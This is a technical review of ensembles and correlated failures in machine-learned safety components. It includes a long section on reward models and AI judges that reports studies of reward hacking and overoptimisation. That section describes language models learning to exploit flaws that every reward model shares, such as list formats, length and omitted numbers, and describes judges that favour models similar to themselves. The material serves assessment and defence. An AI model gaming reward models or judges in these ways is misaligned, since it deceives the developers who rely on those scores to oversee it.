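Here $\bar\ell$ is the average loss of the members and $\ell_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the ensemble. Members train separately when $\beta=0$ and jointly when $\beta=1$. Consider two members that both correctly estimate a distance of 20 metres. If one now adds $c$ metres to its estimate and the other subtracts $c$, their average is still correct, but each has a squared error of $c^2$. The training loss is therefore

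$$(1-\beta)\,c^2$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, training pushes $c$ back towards zero. When $\beta=1$, the loss is zero for every $c$, so nothing prevents the members from drifting apart. When $\beta$ is above 1, the loss falls without limit as $c$ grows.

The two estimates look very diverse when $c$ is large, but they contain no more information than before. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion". They looked for it in ensembles that predicted quantities from four data sets. First, they subtracted each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble's average output, which leaves the combined output unchanged. This typically eliminated about half of the measured diversity of jointly trained ensembles. Then they removed some members at random. When $\beta$ was close to 1, the error increased sharply because the remaining members no longer cancelled each other's errors. Otherwise,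 it increased only slightly.

An assessor can repeat both checks using only the members' outputs, and the first does not need labelled data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training also increased over-training, producing a larger gap between training and test loss.

A small share of joint training may still help. Rosales and colleagues trained three ResNet50 networks with a loss equivalent to $\beta=0.2$, and the ensemble did clearly better on three of four kinds of corrupted image. This is compatible with the results of Jeffares and colleagues, who found problems mainly as $\beta$ approached 1. In the experiments by Rosales and colleagues, directly rewarding disagreement between predictions did not make the ensemble more resilient, and rewarding members for relying on different pixels made training unstable.

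### Over-trained members

Averaging can also change when training should stop. In *Learning with Ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh (1996) analysed ensembles of simple linear models and found that large ensembles work best if their members overfit. Training a single model has to stop before it fits too much noise, but averaging an ensemble removes part of that noise, so its members can train for longer and reduce their bias.

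The earlier example with a single parameter shows this effect. A member that has covered a fraction $s$ of the distance to its best fit has an expected squared error of $(1-s)^2w^2 + s^2v$. Averaging $M$ members whose noise has a correlation of $\rho$ changes this to

$$(1-s)^2w^2 + s^2 v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

The table uses $w=1$ and $v=0.25$ as before, with ten members and a correlation of 0.2.

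| How far training goes | Error of one member | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.085 |
| 93% | 0.221 | 0.065 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.070 |

Each member performs best when its training stops 80% of the way through, but the ensemble performs best when its members stop at 93%. An assessor who tested the members one at a time would prefer those that stopped at 80%, and the resulting ensemble would have 30% more error than one whose members stopped at 93%.

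The benefit depends on each member fitting different noise. If all members fit the same noise, $\rho$ is 1, averaging removes none of it, and the best stopping point is the same as for a single model.

Abe and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the members' flexibility instead of their training time. They combined simple classifiers of handwritten digits and gradually made them wider. Near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit all its training data, the individual classifiers got worse while the ensemble kept improving. Beyond the threshold, the ensemble improved further because its members got better, though they also became less diverse. Over-trained members are therefore most likely to be useful when the individual members have a lot of error that averaging can remove. Modern large networks have less of this error.

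Assessors should therefore judge over-training by the errors in the combined output. They still need to test each member separately if the system may have to run on just one, for example after a hardware fault.

### Combination rules

An ensemble of detectors also needs a rule for deciding when to raise an alarm. Suppose that each of three detectors misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. The table shows the results of three rules in two cases, first when the detectors' errors are independent and then when some inputs are difficult for all three. In the second case, each detector misses 55% of the most difficult tenth of pedestrians and 5% of the rest. Each raises a false alarm in 11% of the most confusing tenth of empty scenes and in 1% of the rest.

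| Rule | Missed, independent (%) | Missed, shared difficulty (%) | False alarms, independent (%) | False alarms, shared difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Any detector raises the alarm | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| At least two agree | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| All three agree | 27.1 | 21.9 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

Shared difficulty most increases the errors that a rule for combining detectors is meant to prevent. When any one of the three detectors can raise the alarm, a rule meant to prevent misses, shared difficulty makes misses 17 times as frequent. When all three must agree, a rule meant to prevent false alarms, it makes false alarms about 17 times as frequent. The errors that a rule makes more common change much less, so a test that mainly counts those errors could overlook the dependence between detectors.

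Letting any detector raise the alarm is the natural choice if a miss could kill someone, but false alarms can be dangerous too. In tests of the TIGARS golf cart, inconsistent distance measurements triggered false braking instructions, and a single false instruction brought the cart to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that stopping in the middle of a junction could be hazardous. They proposed that the cart brake only after several consecutive instructions. This applies an "all agree" rule to successive moments, which reduces false alarms but delays braking for real obstacles.

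### Passing difficult inputs to another model

Not every member of an ensemble has to process every input. Bloomfield and colleagues built a staged ensemble to classify network sessions as clean or as attacks.

1. They trained a first model on half of the available data and used it to score those same sessions.
2. They put the sessions with intermediate scores, which the model was unsure about, into a separate training set.
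3. They trained a second model on these difficult sessions only. Developers can repeat the process to add more models.
4. In use, the first model decides whenever its score is clearly high or low. Otherwise, it passes the session to the second model, and so on.

Bloomfield and colleagues report "significant benefits over a single model", but their technical note gives no figures. The rate at which the first model is confident but wrong limits any benefit, because those inputs never reach the later models. Suppose the first model is confident about 95% of sessions and wrong on 0.5% of those, and would be wrong on 30% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 2.0%. A second model that halves the errors on the difficult sessions would reduce the overall rate to 1.2%, and a perfect second model would reduce it only to about 0.5%.

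The method also depends on the first model's scores for its own training data. If the first model is over-trained, it may give confident scores to sessions it has memorised, leaving few difficult examples for the second model.

The team used a related design in a small radio-controlled car. One model classified the car as being on a straight or in a corner, and one of two specialised models then set the steering angle. Early results were significantly better than with a single model, but the first model sometimes selected the wrong specialised model. The other specialised model could not correct the mistake because it did not receive the image.

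### Retraining can create new joint failures

Bloomfield and colleagues retrained their network-traffic model on twice as much data and tested it on 170,603 sessions. The retrained model misclassified 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. Accuracy still rose from 97.7% to 99%, which implies that retraining also corrected roughly 3,000 sessions, or nearly four for every new error.

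That is a clear improvement for a single model, but it can make an ensemble worse if the new errors coincide with another member's. Suppose that, out of 100,000 inputs, member A fails on 2,300, member B fails on 1,000, and both fail on 40. Retraining A corrects 1,760 of its errors and adds 460 new ones, so it now fails on 1,000. If B fails on 10 of the inputs A now gets right and 60 of those it newly gets wrong, joint failures rise from 40 to 90, even though A's error rate has fallen by more than half.

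Bloomfield and colleagues found such newly broken inputs within ensembles, although retraining improved the ensembles on average. They know of no theory guaranteeing that the benefits of retraining always outweigh this effect. Developers therefore have to measure joint failures again after updating even one member.

When developers update one member of an ensemble of yes-or-no classifiers, they can check for new joint failures without labelling a whole new test set. The update can create a new joint failure only on an input where that member's answer has changed, so developers can run its old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled inputs and label only those where the two differ. In the network experiment, that would have been about 3,800 sessions, or 2% of the test set. This finds the new joint failures in that set, but not failures on kinds of input the set doesn't contain.

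### One larger model

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much memory and computation as a single network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one larger network could provide the same benefits. It compared ensembles with single networks that had similar performance, rather than similar computing requirements. In one comparison, four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had the same Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) on CIFAR-10. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer CIFAR-10 test images.

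A single network's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy on images from a different source. Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles follow the same relationship, even when they combine different architectures. An ensemble does better on unfamiliar images than its members do, but only by as much as its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between ensemble members can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Members disagreed more on images from other sources. But among images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. This makes it doubtful that disagreement between copies of one network gives much warning beyond the members' own uncertainty.

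*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared options of equal size and found that splitting one large network into several smaller, independent ones improves performance if the memory budget is large enough. A developer with plenty of memory may therefore prefer an ensemble for its accuracy, and Abe and colleagues add that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. However, these results don't justify claiming that an ensemble of similar networks protects against hazards that a single good network would miss. They also provide little evidence about ensembles with different sensors, because a larger network cannot recover information that its camera never recorded.

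### A simpler guard

Developers can add a guard instead of more learned models. A guard is a simpler, separately assured component that checks or limits what the learned one can do. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. Conventional navigation software can take control when it detects that the aircraft is about to leave, so the safety case does not have to rely on the learned component. Developers can sometimes change the system to make a guard possible, for instance by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track.

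Prior assurance of a guard also makes testing more informative. After $n$ hours without a failure, an assessor who knows nothing else about a system can expect only about even odds of another $n$ hours without one. If conventional assurance has already given the assessor 95% confidence that the system has no faults, the assessor can expect about $10n$ more hours without a failure after the same test. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that assessors can have this prior confidence in learned components, because nobody understands in enough detail how they work.

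How much a guard helps depends mainly on how many kinds of failure it covers. Suppose a learned driving system makes a dangerous mistake in one of 1,000 situations, and a guard covers 90% of these mistakes and stops 99% of those it covers. Dangerous mistakes then get through in about one of 9,200 situations. If the guard stopped every mistake it covers, this would improve only to one in 10,000, but extending its coverage to 99% would improve it to about one in 50,000. Replacing the guard with a second learned system, as reliable as the first and with a failure correlation of 0.3 between them, would achieve only about one in 3,300.

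A guard for a car has to locate other road users. A guard that uses machine learning to do this is hard to assure, while one that doesn't may brake too often or miss some hazards. In laboratory tests, even the lidar in the golf cart's safety monitor failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest combining both approaches, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system. In a car, a second, different learned system could check the actions of the learned driving system, and a conventional emergency brake could back up both. The second learned system would make emergency braking rarer, and the safety case would not have to assume the two learned systems fail independently.

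This only works if the emergency brake covers the remaining hazards. If the learned systems share one model of the surroundings and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither will react, leaving only the brake to prevent a collision. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

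## Do the same faults affect reward models and AI judges?

Developers of a language model cannot write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people are too slow to grade every answer during training. They therefore train a reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

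$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made.

Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favour good answers, but also bad answers that the reward model overrates. Exploiting such errors to get a high score is called reward hacking.

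If developers optimize too far for the score, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. This is over-training, with the score playing the same role as a classifier's training error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats ordinary overfitting as a special case of the same problem, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

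### A large model in place of people

To find the point where answers start getting worse, researchers need to measure the true quality of a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

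They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point $\pi_0$ to its new state $\pi$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and used its square root as the distance $d$:

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d^2$ is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$. As $d$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

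$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling improves the gold score most at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. The improvement there is 1.0. Choosing from 22,000 answers raises $d$ to 3 and reduces the improvement to 0.75. To test the first formula, Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

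Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the language model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. The model stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given distance did not improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

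Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with variances $v_q$ and $v_z$, choosing an answer with a higher score still raises the expected quality by $v_q/(v_q+v_z)$ times the difference in score. With equal variances, expected quality rises by half that difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving answers.

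The gold model makes these curves measurable, but it leaves out the mistakes people make when comparing answers. Gao and colleagues also caution that errors shared by the gold and proxy models might make the results differ from those with real people.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not fit an explicit formula for its effect. A developer therefore cannot use their formulas to calculate how many human judgements would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

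### Three ways to combine reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$ of an ensemble: their mean $\bar r$, their minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

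$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | Scores of the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, but one member overrates it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.30 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Bad, but all members overrate it | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

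The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, while the other two rules reject it. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

Taking the minimum also requires the members to score on the same scale. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for one prompt does not change the output of the preference formula, so one member might score every answer to that prompt three points lower than the others. The minimum would then be that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

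Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller proxies. The members had the same pre-training and comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but taking the mean score did not prevent it when labels were noisy.

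In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement between members grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean score, compared with about 20% when it used the disagreement penalty. This suggests that the language model was exploiting individual members' mistakes when trained on the mean score.

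These conditions may have been unusually favourable to ensembles, because randomly reversed labels contain no pattern for all members to learn. Human annotators may consistently prefer, say, longer answers, and every member could learn that preference.

### Separate pre-training and shared mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used real human preferences instead. They pre-trained five versions of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times to produce 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, which is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

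They then compared five-member ensembles whose members differed in pre-training with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows results for the largest reward models, which chose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-$n$ sampling. The win rate is the share of posts for which a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
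|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3 |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning, combined by the mean | 87.3 |
| Ensemble with different pre-training, combined by the mean | 90.0 |

Pre-training the ensemble's members differently more than doubled its improvement over a single model, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. It also made reward hacking in reinforcement learning rarer but did not eliminate it. The choice of combination rule made little difference, though the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall.

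The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons. This second evaluation confirmed the advantage of ensembles but revealed more reward hacking.

They then looked for changes in the answers that every member of the ensemble rewarded, and found several. In each case, the ensemble failed along with its members.

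- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data had that format.
- In training for good summaries, the summaries became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original.
- In training for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

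A disagreement penalty cannot prevent such changes because the ensemble's members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can show uncertainty about borderline cases but often fail to do so for inputs far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can move a language model's answers far from that data.

Optimisation also makes rare shared mistakes common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes every ensemble member give it a very high score. A random test of 1,000 answers would contain about one such answer. But if the system chooses the best of 1,000 answers to each prompt, at least one flawed answer will be available about 63% of the time, and the ensemble will choose it. This selection process therefore exposes joint failures much as an attacker's search would, even though nobody intends an attack.

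*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements in an ensemble's average score carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's answers. Adding members brings the average closer to the true reward only by removing errors that the members do not share.

Pre-training several models is expensive, so some developers use cheaper ensembles. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small set of added parameters throughout the network, rather than only its own output layer. But in both designs the members share one pre-trained network, so they lack the diversity that comes from separate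 pre-training, which helped most in the Google experiments.

Even combining models from different developers may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average judgement of four models: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral-Nemo. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. However, one of the four was the model being trained, and the experiment used only the average, so a better ensemble might be possible.

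### Judges that resemble the models they grade

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, without training them on a special set of comparisons. They often choose a judge from a different developer so that a model doesn't grade its own answers. This helps only if the judge and the graded model make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are with a quantity they call CAPA. Unlike failure correlation, it distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer and models that give different ones. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$. Their observed agreement is

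$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. If the models were independent and spread the rest evenly over $m-1$ wrong options, their expected agreement would be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

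$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each choose one of four options with full confidence and are right 80% of the time. Both are right on 68% of questions and both are wrong on 8%. If they choose the same wrong option on three-quarters of the questions they both get wrong, CAPA is 0.25. If they always choose different wrong options, CAPA is 0.08, although their failure correlation is 0.25 in both cases. The difference matters for a judge, because a judge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself.

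Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, first as multiple-choice questions and then in their own words. Nine judges marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges by getting more answers right, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

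Similarity also matters when one model supplies the labels for another's training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. They have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

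In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 | 13 |

After adjusting for other differences, models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models in general, so choosing a judge from another company removes only a little of the problem. Two models on Helm, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

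Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models, and found that this judge typically overrated models less accurate than itself. Suppose that the judge is right on 80% of questions and the graded model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions and scores the model at 64%. If they agreed on only a third of their joint errors, as expected if they chose at random among three wrong options, the score would be exactly 60%. The judge in the study underrated models more accurate than itself because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

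Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are. This adjustment helps identify unusually similar pairs of models, but it should not reassure an assessor about mistakes that almost all models make, because a judge will accept a tempting wrong answer no matter why it is tempting.

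### How much is a panel of judges worth?

Developers often average the verdicts of several judges. Correlated errors make a panel less useful, just as similar video frames make a test set less useful. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the judges are worth about $k/(1+(k-1)\bar\rho)$ independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test.

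The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they voted unanimously. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found shared errors in rough numerical estimates. The errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than others. Removing suspicious reference answers, which could produce this pattern if they were wrong, changed the shared error by only about 5%.

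*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is harder to interpret. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, chance in the shared outcome inflates the correlation, as it did for the house prices. For events with a true probability of 30%, two forecasters who typically misjudge that probability by 15 percentage points, independently of each other, would have errors that correlate at 0.90. The human figures come from earlier research, so they may not be comparable.

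By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. But this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 62 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.36.

Averaging a panel's ratings also cannot remove a preference that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

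### Which tests carry over?

| Test for vision models | Use for reward models and AI judges |
|---|---|
| Joint failures and failure correlation | Works for questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems |
| Disturbed inputs | Works if the change should not improve an answer, such as adding padding |
| Comparison of several training runs | Works, but should include separate pre-training |
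| Early stopping | Works if people judge new answers from each snapshot |
| Test error with a margin | Measures agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong |
| Joint failures on tasks that people cannot check | No equivalent |

The test with disturbed inputs is particularly useful because the assessor does not need to know how good the original answer was. The assessor can add empty phrases to an answer and check whether its score rises. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used similar changes to test for 12 biases and found that even strong judges and reward models remained susceptible to several.

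Early stopping needs more care with a reward model than with a classifier. A pedestrian detector's validation images stay representative during training if the roads do not change, but a reward model's inputs change as the language model learns. Its accuracy on answers collected before training therefore cannot show when reward hacking begins. Developers need people to compare fresh answers from successive snapshots of the language model, and they have to keep those comparisons out of the reward model's training data.

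Human comparisons are an imperfect measure of which answer is better. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60–75% between annotators. If two annotators agree on 70% of comparisons, a reward model that matches one of them 70% of the time may judge answers as well as a second person, or it may have learned the annotators' shared preference for long answers. More comparisons from similar annotators would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

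When people cannot check the answers, assessors can measure only whether models agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and the model it grades does not automatically count as independent verification. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum error rate. If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. But they could both be wrong on any share of the other 90%.

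Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to correct the error estimates for each pair of judge and graded model. An assessor could calculate this correction on mathematics problems and then apply it to research proposals that nobody can yet evaluate. The assessor would then be assuming that the models share mistakes as often on the proposals as on the mathematics problems. This is much like measuring how often two detectors both miss during the day and using that rate for the night.

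## What do standards and worked safety cases ask developers to show?

Assessors usually judge a machine-learned component against published guidance. Several of these documents mention overfitting and a few mention diversity, but they mostly let the developer choose the test and pass mark. The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, shows how one careful team made those choices.

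### Over-training in the guidance

The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems include COM3-2, which requires developers to identify "typical errors" and protect against them. Its examples are overfitting, data leakage, adversarial inputs, too few rare events in the training data and wrong labels. The Club admits that it is "less clear how these errors can be detected and corrected". Its only suggestion for detecting overfitting is to search for single-class neurons, a method that experiments do not support.

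Two other objectives are relevant to the same fault. Under COM3-1, developers have to justify settings such as the number of layers, and the Club says an assessor might expect a structured investigation of how these settings affect the model. Under COM2-3, developers have to measure performance objectively, and the Club recommends using an entirely independent data set for at least part of the measurement, even though it costs more.

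The Club defines verification data as a separate but "possibly overlapping" set that assessors may use independently of the development team. Assessors therefore need to check the verification data for copies of training examples, even if a developer uses the Club's terms correctly.

These quotations come from the January 2022 edition, in which the Safety Critical Systems Club did not yet consider its objectives "proven through use". The Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page describes that edition as a first step towards recognised good practice. The Club published a fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024. In both editions, the Club uses words like "appropriate" and expects developers to justify how they have interpreted them.

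The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York is more specific and asks developers to compare training and test performance to show that a model is not "over-fitted". It gives no figure for how far performance must fall to have "significantly" deteriorated, and even a good model can have a wide gap between training and test performance.

To build a safety case with AMLAS, the University of York's method, developers need separate data for development, internal testing and verification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. Developers test the model during the learning stage and verify it in a separate, later stage. In SACE, its guidance for whole systems, York marks required elements with the word "shall", which makes requirements easier to tell from suggestions.

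### Diversity in the guidance

York's advice on ensembles comes from Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*. They write that "independence of failures should not be assumed" and that estimates of failure correlation should rest on experimental data where possible. They recommend considering different development tools, architectures and training data, as well as a testing team independent of the developers. They also want developers to weigh the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and openings for attackers.

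They give the example of the 2003 power blackout in North America, where backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems. Their advice matches the experiments on joint failures, but they do not specify how much correlation is acceptable or how many tests developers need to measure it.

### Aviation, medicine, roads and EU law

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean published two reports on neural networks, in 2020 and 2021. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA expects applicants to provide quantified bounds on generalisation and to consider bias and variance when choosing a model. This is closer to a mathematical requirement than the York guidance is. But bounds based on training data alone are usually too loose for this purpose, so applicants will probably need test data too. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint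 aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models that do not keep learning in service.

Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued ten principles for machine learning in 2021. The regulators identify overfitting as a known risk and want test data to be independent of training data, including in the patients and clinical sites it comes from. An international group of regulators published its own version in January 2025. These principles do not set a maximum error, and a single limit would be hard to set for both a skin-cancer detector and a heart monitor.

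ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It complements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover, but the developer must still argue that the product is safe enough.

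The EU AI Act mentions overfitting only in its definition of validation data. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require them to show that the redundant parts fail on different inputs, so two copies of the same model could count as redundancy.

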